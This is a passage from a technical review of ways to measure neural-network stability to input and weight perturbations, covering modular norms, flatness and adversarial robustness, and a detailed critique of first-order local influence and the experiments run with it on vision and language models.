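For a linear layer, the operator norm of a weight change is the largest factor by which the change can stretch an input. In the earlier example of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the random noise and the targeted change moved the output equally far. Their sizes differed by a factor of 64 in the ordinary norm, but differ by a factor of only about 2 in the operator norm.

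When one module feeds another, their sensitivities multiply, and the second module's sensitivity also multiplies the effect of any weight change in the first. Suppose the modules have sensitivities of 2 and 3, and their weight changes have norms of 0.01 and 0.02. The first weight change can move the final output by 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 and the second by 0.02, for a total of 0.05. An input change of 0.005 can add another 2 × 3 × 0.005 = 0.03.

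The modular norm itself would give 0.06 for the weight changes, because it also uses a "mass" that the engineer assigns to each module to control how fast it learns:

norm = max(s₂ × (m/m₁) × n₁, (m/m₂) × n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the norms of the two weight changes, s₂ is the second module's sensitivity, m₁ and m₂ are the masses, and m is their sum. With equal masses, the result is 0.06, the larger of 3 × 2 × 0.01 and 2 × 0.02. With masses of 3 and 1, it would be 0.08, although the network and the weight changes are the same. Someone measuring stability could avoid the arbitrary choice of masses by adding up the separate limits.

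Loose limits are a more serious problem. For a chain of 32 layers, each with a sensitivity of 1.5, the limit on overall sensitivity is about 430,000. That limit is correct but almost useless for predicting the effect of a typo. The definition also requires bounds on the size of each layer's inputs and weights, which ordinary released models aren't guaranteed to satisfy. Tsai and colleagues derive a related limit on how far the answer margin can fall when inputs and weights change together.

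### Whether one kind of stability implies the other

A model can be stable to input changes without being stable to weight changes. The two rescaled ReLU networks described earlier respond identically to every input change, but the same noise on the last weight affects one far more than the other.

The reverse implication, from stability under weight changes to stability under input changes, is better supported. By the single-layer identity, a model that withstands every change of up to 10 percent to its first layer's weights must also withstand a 10 percent change in that layer's input. The model must withstand every such weight change, not just random noise, because the weight change equivalent to the input change points in one particular direction, which random noise will almost never match. Researchers have therefore asked whether models whose loss is flat around the trained weights also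 resist adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause a mistake.

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, split an image classifier into a feature extractor and a last layer. Altering the image changes the features, and they rewrite this change as a change to the last layer's weights. They then limit the damage using the curvature of the loss with respect to those weights. If the loss is at a minimum and the image moves by a distance δ, then

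rise in loss ≤ δ²L²κ / (2r²) + δ³kmL⁶ / (24r³)

L is the Lipschitz constant of the feature extractor, r is the minimum feature norm, k is the number of classes, and m is the number of features. The relative sharpness, κ, is the curvature multiplied by the squared norm of the weights. A flatter model has a smaller κ, which lowers the limit on the damage.

Flatness appears only in the first term. With δ = 0.1, L = r = 1, κ = 2, ten classes and 512 features, the first term is 0.01 and the second is 0.21, and the second would stay the same even if the model were perfectly flat. Walter and colleagues don't present the formula as a tight guarantee, and they conclude that flatness protects a model only against small changes around the points where flatness was measured.

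They also find that flatness partly measures confidence. For each image, κ is proportional to the sum of p(1 − p) over the classes, where p is the probability the model gives to each class. With two classes, the sum is 0.42 for probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and about 0.02 for 0.99 and 0.01. The more confident prediction is about 21 times flatter, whether or not it is correct.

In experiments on ResNet-18, an image classifier, multiplying the last layer's weights by up to 50 made the model more confident and therefore flatter. During an attack, the loss of the flattest version stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. But multiplying every logit by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the extra flatness did not change the model's answers, and the same altered images fool every version.

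A stronger attack led the model into what Walter and colleagues call the "uncanny valley". Sharpness rose as the image approached the point where the model changed its answer, then fell nearly to zero as the model became confident in the wrong answer. Low sharpness at an altered input therefore doesn't show that the answer is still right.

All of these results come from image classifiers. In networks built from simple ReLU layers, curvature in the earlier layers comes from the last one, so Walter and colleagues study only the last layer. They note that this does not hold for transformers, because attention can add its own curvature. For language models, the closest result is the guarantee that Chen and colleagues derive from the basin's width, which covers only swaps between tokens with very similar embeddings.

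The evidence for a link is better when researchers measure flatness on attacked inputs. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) reports that image classifiers resist attacks on new images better when changing their weights has little effect on their loss on attacked images. This measurement combines an input change with a weight change, so it can't show that a test of the weights alone would predict stability to input changes.

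## Computing first-order local influence for inputs and parameters

First-order local influence (FI) measures a change to a pixel, a token's embedding or a weight by how far it moves the output distribution, so it needs no conversion between the sizes of input and weight changes. It can rank single pixels, embedding dimensions or weights in some settings. But for a whole input or a whole set of parameters, FI depends only on the model's confidence in its answer, so it can't show whether the model is more sensitive to input changes or parameter changes.

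### From statistics to language models

FI comes from a branch of statistics that checks whether a result depends too heavily on a few data points or assumptions. In 1986, R. Dennis Cook proposed making a small change to a statistical model, such as giving one observation slightly less weight, and plotting how the result responds. He measured influence by the curvature of that plot.

*Perturbation selection and influence measures in local influence analysis* (Zhu, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2007) points out that this curvature can give ambiguous answers when the plot also has a slope. For a single perturbed quantity, the curvature is f″ / (1 + f′²)^(3/2), where f′ is the slope and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. Suppose one model has a slope of 1 and an f″ of 2, and another has a slope of 0.1 and an f″ of 0.5. Their curvatures are 0.71 and 0.49. If the statistician reports the same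 results in millimeters instead of centimeters, both f′ and f″ become ten times larger and the curvatures become 0.02 and 1.77, so the change of units alone reverses the order of the two models.

Zhu and colleagues also wanted to correct for perturbations of unequal size. In a medical study, for example, some patients may have many more measurements than others. Changing the weight of a patient with many measurements alters more of the data, so it will probably have a larger effect even if nothing about that patient is unusual. They therefore divided the effect of a perturbation by its size, which they measured by how far it moves the model's probabilities.

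Shu and Zhu extended this measure to image classifiers in 2019, allowing perturbations of the image, the parameters or both. Dai and colleagues then applied it to language models, with tokens or answer options in place of image classes. The statistician Hongtu Zhu co-wrote all three papers.

### Measuring how far the output moves

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's probabilities respond to a parameter. For one parameter, it is

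G = Σ pᵢ sᵢ²

where pᵢ is the probability of option i, and sᵢ is the rate at which the logarithm of pᵢ changes as the parameter moves. Suppose two options have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the parameter adds directly to the first option's logit. The rates are then 0.3 and −0.7, so G is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49, or 0.21.

If the parameter moves by a small amount δ, the squared distance between the old and new output distributions is about Gδ², which is also about twice their KL divergence. For example, moving the probabilities from (0.7, 0.3) to (0.6, 0.4) takes a logit change of 0.44. Here G is 0.21, so the estimated divergence is half of 0.21 × 0.44², or 0.020, close to the exact value of 0.022.

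With several parameters, G becomes a matrix. Its diagonal entries are the Fisher information of each parameter, and the other entries measure how similarly each pair of parameters changes the probabilities. The same definition works for pixels and embedding dimensions.

The perturbation manifold is the set of output distributions that a model can produce under the permitted perturbations, with distances measured by Fisher information. The parameter values are its coordinates. Equal changes in a coordinate can correspond to different distances, just as one degree of longitude is about 111 kilometers at the equator but only 56 at a latitude of 60 degrees. The Fisher matrix converts changes in the coordinates to distances.

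FI and Fisher information are different quantities, although an earlier preprint by Dai and colleagues sometimes expands "FI" as "Fisher Information". FI divides by Fisher information, so a parameter can have a high FI and almost no Fisher information.

### Deriving the formula

Dai and colleagues choose f = −log p as the objective, where p is the probability of the option the model predicts. Let g be the gradient of f with respect to the perturbed quantities. If these quantities move a small distance t in a direction h, then f changes by about t gᵀh, and the output distribution moves a squared distance of about t² hᵀGh. The squared change in f per squared distance is therefore

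(gᵀh)² / (hᵀGh)

FI is the largest value of this ratio over all directions. We can find it by rescaling the perturbation so that the Fisher matrix becomes the identity matrix, which makes ordinary distance equal to distance between outputs. In the new coordinates, the gradient is G^(−1/2)g. The slope is steepest along this gradient, where the squared slope equals the gradient's squared length, gᵀG⁻¹g.

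This requires G to have an inverse, which it lacks when there are more perturbed quantities than options. Four probabilities must add up to 1, so only three of them can vary independently. However many weights a model has, they can move these probabilities in at most three independent directions. Shu and Zhu therefore use the pseudoinverse G⁺, which inverts G only along directions that move the output:

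FI = gᵀG⁺g

Leaving out the other directions loses nothing, because a perturbation that changes no probability can't change f either.

For a single parameter, FI is g²/G. Changing the parameter's units so that its stored value is k times larger divides its gradient g by k and its Fisher information G by k², so FI stays the same. Shu and Zhu prove the same result for any smooth, reversible change of coordinates. Multiplying f by a constant c, for example to convert nats to bits, multiplies every FI score by c², so the ranking stays the same.

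### An example with four options

Suppose a model gives options A to D probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Parameter u adds to A's logit and parameter v adds to B's. Parameter w acts like u but is 1,000 times weaker.

| Parameter | Effect of raising it by 1 | Gradient of f | Fisher information | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | A's logit rises by 1 | −0.3 | 0.21 | 0.429 |
| v | B's logit rises by 1 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.111 |
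| w | A's logit rises by 0.001 | −0.0003 | 0.00000021 | 0.429 |

For u, the log-probability of A changes at a rate of 0.3 and those of the other three at −0.7. The Fisher information is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and FI is 0.09/0.21 = 0.429. For v, the rate is 0.9 for B and −0.1 for the other three, so the Fisher information is 0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.09, and FI is 0.01/0.09 = 0.111.

The gradient for parameter w is 1,000 times smaller than for u, and its Fisher information is a million times smaller, so the two parameters have the same FI. FI therefore doesn't distinguish a parameter that barely matters from an important one written in different units.

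### Computing FI for large models

For a model with seven billion parameters, the full Fisher matrix G would have 49 billion billion entries. Shu and Zhu avoid building it by forming a much smaller matrix L, with one column per option. Each column is the gradient of that option's log-probability multiplied by the square root of the option's probability. Since G = LLᵀ, L contains everything they need. With four options, L has 28 billion entries.

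A singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks L into perpendicular directions qᵢ, each with a strength sᵢ called a singular value. Then

FI = Σ (qᵢᵀg)² / sᵢ²

where the sum covers only the directions with a nonzero strength. With four options there are at most three, and the decomposition needs nothing larger than a 4 by 4 matrix once L is available.

Dai and colleagues follow the same approach, but their formulas contain errors. They call the smaller matrix B₀ and write G as B₀ᵀB₀. With four options, that product is a 4 by 4 matrix, but G should have a row and a column for every parameter, so the order should be B₀B₀ᵀ. Their final expression for FI also includes a matrix R₀ that they never define. Anyone implementing the measure should use Shu and Zhu's version.

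Scoring single weights requires one division per weight and no decomposition, so Dai and colleagues give FI the same order of computational complexity as the Jacobian norm. They treat each pixel's red, green and blue channels as one block of three numbers. They estimate that this makes FI about nine times slower, but on Qwen2VL-7B it took only twice as long, at 0.38 seconds per image against 0.19.

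Dai and colleagues' formulas for the amount of computation leave out the number of options. Each option needs its own gradient, which takes little computation for four answer letters but is impractical for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens. They recommend using only the options relevant to the task, or grouping tokens into classes such as neutral and toxic. A tester could also estimate the Fisher information for a single weight over the full vocabulary by drawing tokens from the model's own distribution and averaging the squared gradients of their log-probabilities.

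For longer answers, Dai and colleagues compute FI at each token and average it over the different texts the model might have written up to that point. They then combine these averages across tokens, either with a plain average over a fixed number of tokens or by giving each token a weight γ times that of the one before, where γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.9, the first five tokens receive 41 percent of the total weight.

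The experiments use the plain average over five tokens, estimated from ten generated responses per prompt. Five tokens may cover little more than "Sure, here is a", so the result contains almost no information about the rest of a long answer. The paper also doesn't specify which classes it uses for open-ended text, and that choice can have a large effect. If the classes are the full vocabulary, positions where many words would fit equally well can have very high scores, even though swapping one suitable word for another may do no harm.

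### Comparison with the Jacobian norm and SNIP

The Jacobian norm uses only the gradient:

Jacobian norm = √(Σ gᵢ²)

For a single parameter, the norm is the size of the gradient, so u, v and w score 0.3, 0.1 and 0.0003. The norm ranks w last, whereas FI ties w with u. But the norm depends on units, so expressing u in different units could give it the same score as w.

Dai and colleagues give another reason for preferring FI. They argue that the Jacobian norm considers only the predicted option and misses how close the others are. They note that a model that gives its top option a probability of 0.3 is less stable than one that gives it 0.9. But the Jacobian norm is also higher for the less stable model. For a parameter that adds to the top option's logit, the gradient has size 1 − p, so the norm rises from 0.1 at p = 0.9 to 0.7 at p = 0.3, while FI rises from 0.11 to 2.33.

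SNIP, a score developed for pruning, multiplies each parameter by its gradient:

SNIP = √(Σ (θᵢgᵢ)²)

Here θᵢ is the parameter's stored value. Dai and colleagues print the perturbation symbol instead, which would make every score zero before anything changes. SNIP estimates how much setting one parameter to zero would change f. If u is 2, the estimate is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. The real rise in f is 1.07, because the gradient grows as the parameter falls.

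According to Dai and colleagues, only FI among these measures is invariant to reparameterization. That is true for general changes of coordinates, but SNIP is also invariant to simple rescaling. If the stored value of u becomes 2,000 and its gradient 0.0003, SNIP is still 0.6. If w is a weak parameter with a value of 2 and the same gradient, its SNIP score is 0.0006. Because SNIP includes the size of the stored value, it can distinguish a weak parameter from a strong one expressed in smaller units. This makes it better suited to pruning than to rounding or random noise, whose size may have little to do with each parameter's value.

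Dai and colleagues also compare FI with saliency maps, which multiply the slope for the predicted option by the combined slopes for the others. These maps assign a score of zero whenever the slopes have the wrong signs, so a parameter that does harm when it decreases but not when it increases can score zero. FI squares the gradient, so the sign doesn't affect its score.

### What invariance costs

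The invariance of FI has a consequence that neither Shu and Zhu nor Dai and colleagues derive. Let p be the probability of the predicted option, and suppose a small perturbation changes log p at a rate a. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the log-probabilities of the other options must change at a probability-weighted average rate of −pa/(1 − p).

For a given a, the output moves the shortest distance when all the other options change at exactly this rate. Its squared distance, per squared step, is then

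pa² + (1 − p) × (pa/(1 − p))² = a²p/(1 − p)

Dividing the squared change in f, which is a², by this distance gives (1 − p)/p. No perturbation can have a higher FI. If a perturbation also shifts probability among the other options, the output moves farther without any extra change in f, so its FI is lower. For any single parameter, pixel channel or embedding dimension,

FI = (1 − p)/p × share

where the share is the part of the squared distance that comes from moving probability between the predicted option and all the others. In the example, (1 − p)/p is 0.3/0.7 = 0.429. For u the share is 100 percent, because raising A's logit leaves the proportions of B, C and D unchanged. For v it is 26 percent, because most of the movement comes from B gaining on C and D.

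A block of parameters has a higher FI than a single one because FI uses the best combination of them. Parameter v alone has an FI of 0.111. Adding a parameter that raises C's logit brings the block's FI to 0.25, and then adding one that raises D's logit brings it to 0.429. The three parameters can raise the logits of B, C and D together, which has the same effect on the probabilities as lowering A's logit. Adding more parameters can't increase FI further.

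The same argument applies with K options, where the probabilities can move in K − 1 independent directions. Any block that can move them in all of these directions can also move them in the direction that maximizes FI, so its FI is exactly (1 − p)/p.

A whole prompt or image nearly always meets this condition, since it contains thousands of numbers and the test involves only a few options. A whole set of parameters meets it too, because the last matrix typically has a separate row for each option's logit. The FI is therefore the same for the whole input, for all the parameters, and for both together, so the joint FI can't be used to detect an interaction between an input change and a parameter change.

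These scores can be computed without gradients and, like the flatness measure that Walter and colleagues studied, reflect the model's confidence. If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.7, every score is 0.429, whether a typo would barely affect the answer or reverse it.

Shu and Zhu's experiments are consistent with this result. They trained two image classifiers, ResNet50 and DenseNet121, on photographs in ten classes and on handwritten digits. On the photographs, they computed FI for perturbations of the whole image and then of all the network's parameters, and found "quite similar" patterns. DenseNet121 mostly had lower scores in both tests, which they interpret as lower sensitivity to both kinds of change. But if both scores equal (1 − p)/p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label, then the two tests measured the same thing, and the lower scores mean that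 DenseNet121 usually gave the correct label a higher probability.

The scores for individual layers have the same problem. Shu and Zhu found stable patterns across layers and concluded that neither network's design seemed to need changing. With ten classes, any layer that can move the probabilities in nine independent directions has the same FI as the whole network. The formula therefore predicts a stable pattern for almost any design, including one with a fragile layer.

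Shu and Zhu also recommend choosing a network with low FI on both training and test images. In a version of the test that used the predicted label, a tenth of the test images scored above 0.343 for ResNet50 and above 0.097 for DenseNet121. These thresholds correspond to confidence of 74 and 91 percent, respectively. Choosing the network with lower scores means choosing the more confident one, which is a poor rule if its confidence isn't justified.

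FI did better at finding unusual images. Shu and Zhu made 3,000 confusing examples by overlapping two handwritten digits and labeling each example at random as one of the two. They trained the networks further with these examples included, then tried to pick them out from the 54,000 ordinary training images. FI clearly beat the Jacobian norm on precision and recall, although the two were almost level on the ROC curve. But ranking images by (1 − p)/p is the same as ranking them by how little probability the network gives to the label, so the ordinary training loss would give the same ranking.

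### How pixel rankings arise

With only two options, every parameter, pixel or embedding dimension that has any effect on the answer gets the same FI, because 100 percent of that effect is a shift in probability between those two options. FI therefore can't rank a model's weights by their effect on a single yes-or-no question.

With four options, single weights and single embedding dimensions can have different scores, but color pixels generally can't. A pixel has three channels, and four probabilities can move in three independent directions. If the channels have independent effects on the probabilities, every pixel has the maximum score, (1 − p)/p.

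Shu and Zhu avoided this tie on color photographs by scoring each channel separately and averaging the three results. *mFI-PSO* (Shu, Shi and colleagues, 2020), a method for making adversarial images, also treats each channel as a separate pixel. One channel can move ten class probabilities in only one direction, so its share can be anything from 0 to 100 percent. In Shu and Zhu's demonstrations, slightly changing the highest-scoring pixel altered the prediction for a handwritten 8 and a photograph of a truck.

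Shu and Zhu also scored square regions of 3 by 3, 5 by 5 and 7 by 7 pixels. A 3 by 3 square of a grayscale digit contains nine numbers, enough to move ten probabilities in all nine independent directions, so every 3 by 3 square should get the same score. In the published maps, the vulnerable areas grow with the size of the square, but the edges of the images remain less sensitive. Either the pixels near the edges don't have independent effects, or the software ignored some very weak effects. The paper doesn't state a cutoff for weak singular values, but Shu and Zhu have published a script for each experiment, so anyone repeating the maps should check the cutoff there.

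The pixel scores of Dai and colleagues are harder to explain. Their preprint, posted in March 2025 and revised that July, describes the pixel test in more detail than the later conference version. The test has four answer options and perturbs all three channels of each pixel. On the food-web diagram, background pixels scored between 0 and 1, and some near the kelp and starfish reached 4.9. But the model gave its answer a probability of 0.72, so no score should exceed 0.28/0.72, or about 0.39.

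The only other probability mentioned, 0.28 for "kelp", brings the total to 1, so the question may have had only two options, or any others may have had almost no probability. With two options, all the pixels that affect the answer would tie at 0.39 even if their channels weren't independent.

Several choices in the software could separate the pixels, but only some could produce a score of 4.9.

| Possible choice | Can it separate the pixels? | Could it give 4.9 here? |
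|---|---|---|
| Ignore directions with small singular values | Yes | No, this can only lower FI |
| Add a small constant to the diagonal of G | Yes | No, this can only lower FI |
| Score each channel separately and average | Yes, with more than two options | No, the limit is still 0.39 |
| Use the whole vocabulary as the set of options | Yes | Yes, if the answer's probability in the full vocabulary is 0.17 or less |
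| Use four options without rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 | Yes | Yes, if the answer's unscaled probability is 0.20 or less |

The last two are possible because a model can give much of its probability to tokens other than the answer letters. The reported 0.72 could be a probability calculated afterward over the answer options alone. A software error, perhaps related to the misprinted formula, could also be the cause. The conference version drops the figure of 4.9 but still treats each pixel as a block of three channels. It specifies no cutoff and has no link to code, so the cause remains unclear.

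Masking the top-ranked pixels did more harm than masking random ones, so the ranking isn't simply numerical noise. But if it depended on a singular-value cutoff or an added constant, it would no longer be fully invariant. It would change with the units of the perturbed quantities, because a direction that is weak in one set of units may be strong in another. A tester who reports pixel FI should therefore state the set of options, whether their probabilities add up to 1, how the channels were combined and any cutoff.

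Averaging over questions also affects rankings. The preprint calculates FI for each question and takes the mean, which is necessary for scoring weights because their effects differ between questions. But the maximum FI is 1.5 on a question the model answers with a probability of 0.4 and only 0.01 at 0.99, so one uncertain question can count for as much as about 150 confident ones. Averaging can separate weights even on yes-or-no questions, but only by which questions they affect, not how strongly they affect them.

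### What FI can and cannot compare

For a single question with three or more options, FI can rank individual weights, channels or embedding dimensions by how directly they move probability toward or away from the predicted answer. It can rank weights and embedding dimensions together because it doesn't depend on their units. No other measure in Dai and colleagues' comparison allows this under general changes of coordinates.

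But a parameter can rank high even if realistic changes to it do little harm. Suppose parameter v in the example were five times stronger. Its FI would still be 0.111, well below the 0.429 of the very weak parameter w. Raising v by 0.5 would add 2.5 to B's logit, enough to overcome A's lead of 1.95 and change the answer. Moving w by 0.5 would change A's logit by only 0.0005. If a quantizer's rounding errors were this large, an engineer who used FI to decide which parameter to protect would mistakenly choose w.

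The missing information is in the Fisher matrix. For a single parameter,

g² = FI × G

The squared gradient thus combines how directly the parameter affects the answer (FI) with how far it moves the output per unit of change (G). Zhu and colleagues interpret the diagonal entries of G as how much perturbation each component introduces, and they recommend rescaling the components to equalize these amounts. This is sensible when a statistician designs the perturbation and can choose its size, but quantization and typing errors already have sizes of their own.

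A tester who computes FI already has G for each parameter and should report both. With a rounding error of 0.1, half of Gδ² gives a KL divergence of about 0.001 for u and 0.000000001 for w, although FI gives the two parameters the same score. For a whole quantizer, δ is the full vector of rounding errors, and half of δᵀGδ accounts for errors that reinforce or cancel each other. The same formula works for a shift in a prompt's embeddings, using the Fisher matrix for the input, and gives a result in the same units. The approximation holds only for small changes, so for coarse rounding or a typo that replaces whole tokens, the tester has to run the model with the change and measure the divergence directly.

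## What experiments with first-order local influence found

Dai and colleagues tested FI mainly by altering the pixels, embedding dimensions or parameters with the highest FI and measuring how far accuracy fell. These changes nearly always reduced accuracy much more than random ones did. On recent models, however, they reduced it only slightly more than changes chosen with the simpler Jacobian norm. The tests on parameters did not include the Jacobian norm.

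### Masking pixels

For images, Dai and colleagues used MMBench, a multiple-choice benchmark, and masked the ten pixels in each picture that ranked highest by either FI or the Jacobian norm. Qwen-VL's accuracy at recognizing actions fell from 81.4 percent to 32.0 percent with FI and to 66.8 percent with the Jacobian norm. With ten random pixels masked, its accuracy was 81.2 percent. The newer Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on the same task fell from 89.0 percent to 76.8 percent with FI and to 77.8 percent with the Jacobian norm.

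The table averages the results over four kinds of question: recognizing actions, attributes and celebrities, and reasoning about what things are for.

| Model | Unmasked | Random | Saliency map | Jacobian norm | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL | 73.3 | 73.2 | 70.5 | 69.1 | 45.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 93.1 | 92.5 | 76.9 | 75.9 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 93.1 | 92.8 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 75.9 |

FI's 24-point lead on Qwen-VL is partly due to the Jacobian norm's poor performance there. Masking the pixels it ranked highest raised accuracy on attributes from 54.9 to 58.7 percent, and on celebrities from 88.2 to 90.6 percent. On the two newer models, the same method lowered accuracy by 15 to 17 points. The paper doesn't explain why the Jacobian norm failed on one model and worked on the others. FI's lead of about two points on the newer models is probably a better estimate of what it adds.

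Even that lead is less certain than it looks, because the results for the two newer models may not be independent. Their accuracy before masking is identical to three decimal places on all four kinds of question, which is unlikely for models of different sizes. Their scores for reasoning about function are also identical under FI, the Jacobian norm and saliency maps. On action recognition, each of the 7B model's three scores is 4.7 or 4.8 points higher than the 3B model's. A copying error could explain the repeated entries, but the paper doesn't include the raw results needed to check this.

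It is also unclear how much of each picture Dai and colleagues masked. Their preprint reports the same Qwen-VL results but describes masking the top ten "patches" rather than pixels. In an image of 448 by 448 pixels, ten pixels are 0.005 percent of the picture, while ten patches of 14 by 14 pixels are about 1 percent. The preprint also includes a fifth kind of question, comparing attributes, on which masking by the Jacobian norm reduced accuracy more than masking by FI (to 43 percent, against 46). The conference version omits this result.

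### Perturbing embeddings

For text, Dai and colleagues took the 0.1 percent of embedding dimensions that each measure ranked highest and perturbed them in the direction that makes the model's predicted answer less likely. The table shows average accuracy on MMLU questions about business, geography, culture and law.

| Model | Original | Random | SNIP | Saliency map | Jacobian norm | FI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
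| Pythia-1B | 29.0 | 28.8 | 26.2 | 25.1 | 24.5 | 24.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 76.7 | 76.0 | 66.9 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 60.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.3 | 81.8 | 74.6 | 74.5 | 74.6 | 73.7 |

FI gave the lowest accuracy in all 12 combinations of model and subject. This consistency is the best evidence that the difference is real, but FI's accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.7 points below the next lowest. The paper gives neither error bars nor the number of questions for these tests. In a set of 200 questions, one point would be two questions.

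FI's lead in this test is also hard to explain. For a small step along the gradient, the rise in f is approximately the length of the step times the norm of the gradient over the chosen dimensions. Suppose three dimensions have gradients of 3, 2 and 1, and the attacker may change two of them. Choosing the first two gives a norm of √13, or about 3.6, and every other pair gives less. Ranking by Jacobian norm always puts the dimensions with the largest gradients first, so for small steps on a single question no other ranking can raise f more. FI's lead must come from steps too large for this approximation, from another detail of the procedure, or from chance. The paper doesn't state the size of the steps, so the test has no perturbation budget.

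According to the preprint, the attack changed only the first token of each prompt, so it may have altered only about two dimensions, or 0.1 percent of a 2,048-dimensional embedding. The conference version doesn't specify which tokens the attack changed. Its Pythia-1B results for FI, the Jacobian norm and saliency maps match the preprint's, so at least those seem to come from the first-token attack.

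Accuracy is a poor measure of this attack because the attack pushes the model away from its predicted answer whether or not that answer is right. Pythia-1B gets 71 percent of the questions wrong. If the attack replaced every answer with one of the other three options at random, about a third of those wrong answers would become right, and accuracy would be 24 percent. Accuracy with FI is also 24 percent, but a much weaker attack could produce the same score. Counting changed answers would distinguish an attack that changes every answer from a weaker one.

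Dai and colleagues also tested three smaller Pythia models in the preprint, and FI did not always perform best. In the 70-million-parameter model, saliency maps reduced accuracy on business questions to 0.2 percent, compared with 11.0 percent for FI. The researchers interpret this low score as a sign that saliency maps are unreliable, although lower accuracy is the better result in this test. The conference version omits these models. The models were too weak for their results to be strong evidence for or against FI.

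### Adding instructions to the prompt

Dai and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a prompt affects how sensitive a model is to changes in an image. They asked Qwen-VL about the food-web diagram again, adding one of two instructions to the question. The "aggressive" instruction was to consider every detail in the image. The "safe" instruction was to focus on the entities and their relationships and disregard noise or possible masks.

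The aggressive instruction raised the average and maximum FI of the pixels, and the safe one shifted the scores downward. Dai and colleagues conclude that a careful prompt makes the model more stable to changes in less relevant parts of the image. But the upper limit on FI falls as confidence rises, so a prompt that simply makes the model more confident also tends to lower the scores. The paper doesn't report the model's confidence under each instruction before masking, which would help separate these explanations.

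A follow-up test casts doubt on whether lower scores mean a more stable answer. With the safe instruction, masking only the two top-ranked pixels made the model answer "kelp", with a probability of 0.64. In the original test without the instruction, masking ten pixels gave that wrong answer a probability of 0.57. The study used one question about one picture, so it shows how FI could be used but provides little evidence about prompts in general.

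### Zeroing parameters

Dai and colleagues tested the ranking of parameters by calculating FI for every element of the weight matrices. They then compared setting the highest-scoring parameters to zero with setting the same number of randomly chosen parameters to zero.

On MMLU, zeroing 2 to 3 percent of Qwen2-7B's parameters by FI lowered performance by up to 75 percent, while zeroing 5 percent at random often made almost no difference. In a case study on geography, removing just 1 percent by FI pushed accuracy below the 25 percent expected from guessing. (The preprint gives the model in that case study as Qwen2, and the conference version as Qwen2.5.)

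Other models needed much heavier damage. Dai and colleagues used ROUGE-1 to measure how many words each response shared with the original model's response on AlpacaEval, a test of following open-ended instructions. The unaltered model scores 1.

| Model | 6% zeroed by FI | 6% at random | 10% zeroed by FI | 10% at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.68 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
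| Llama2-7B | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.33 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

At 6 percent, FI did much more harm than random removal in the two Qwen models but only slightly more in the Llama models. The second AlpacaEval measure was how often a model's response beat one from GPT-3.5 Turbo, corrected for length. Llama3-8B's win rate was 0.42 before removal, 0.40 after zeroing 6 percent by FI, and 0.38 after zeroing 6 percent at random. At 10 percent, it was zero with FI and 0.12 with random removal.

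The widest gap in the table, for Llama2-13B at 10 percent, depends on a doubtful score of 0.68 under random removal. The model scored 0.43 with 8 percent of its parameters randomly removed and 0.19 with 12 percent removed. Removing more parameters might raise the score slightly by chance, but the rise of 0.25 between 8 and 10 percent is far larger than the reported variation between runs (0.06 at 8 percent and 0.01 at 10 percent).

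LLaVA-1.5-13B, which accepts images, followed a similar pattern on the four kinds of MMBench question. With 3 percent of its parameters zeroed, it averaged 84.3 percent when the parameters were chosen by FI and 87.5 percent when they were chosen at random. With 10 percent zeroed, the averages were 62.5 and 78.3 percent, and with 15 percent zeroed, they were 31.3 and 65.5 percent. The paper gives no score for the unaltered model, so the effect of zeroing the first 3 percent is unknown.

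### Why beating random removal proves little

Several other studies have found that a few parameters can be essential to a language model. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that removing a single parameter can raise perplexity a thousandfold and reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. *The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (Qin et al., 2026) reports that masking 3 to 10 neurons destroyed language ability.

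These results support the claim by Dai and colleagues that fragility is concentrated in a small part of the model. They also make the removal test much easier to pass. One percent of a seven-billion-parameter model is 70 million parameters. If one of them is essential, removing that one parameter alone could cause the whole collapse, even if FI ranked the other 69,999,999 no better than chance.

The random control makes this problem slightly worse. According to the preprint, Dai and colleagues drew the control parameters from those with lower FI. A random 5 percent of all parameters would have a 5 percent chance of including any particular essential parameter, but this control can never include one with a high FI.

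A fairer comparison would use another method of ranking parameters. SNIP is the obvious candidate because it estimates the effect of setting a parameter to zero. Dai and colleagues included SNIP in the embedding test, which did not set any parameters to zero, but left it out of the removal tests.

In *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) ranked parameters by their stored value times the gradient of the loss. For a single parameter, SNIP uses the same kind of product but drops the sign. Zeroing about 1,500 parameters of LLaMA3.2-3B, or 0.5 per million, brought the model's scores close to zero on most of the four coding, math and common-sense benchmarks.

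Datta and colleagues found similar collapses in Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B after removing at most two parameters per million. With 8,000 parameters removed, Qwen3-4B responded to one math problem by writing the name "Greg" repeatedly. It still solved the problem when the same number of parameters, chosen by gradient alone or size alone, were removed instead.

On AlpacaEval, a comparable collapse in the Llama models required zeroing about 10 percent of the parameters, selected by FI, which is 50,000 times the share that Datta and colleagues removed. This shows that a ranking can be far better than random and still miss most of what makes a parameter important. FI probably has this weakness because it doesn't account for how strongly a parameter affects the output. The results don't directly rank the two methods, because the studies used different models and tasks, and Datta and colleagues' masking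 comparison did not include FI.

### Protecting parameters in a merge

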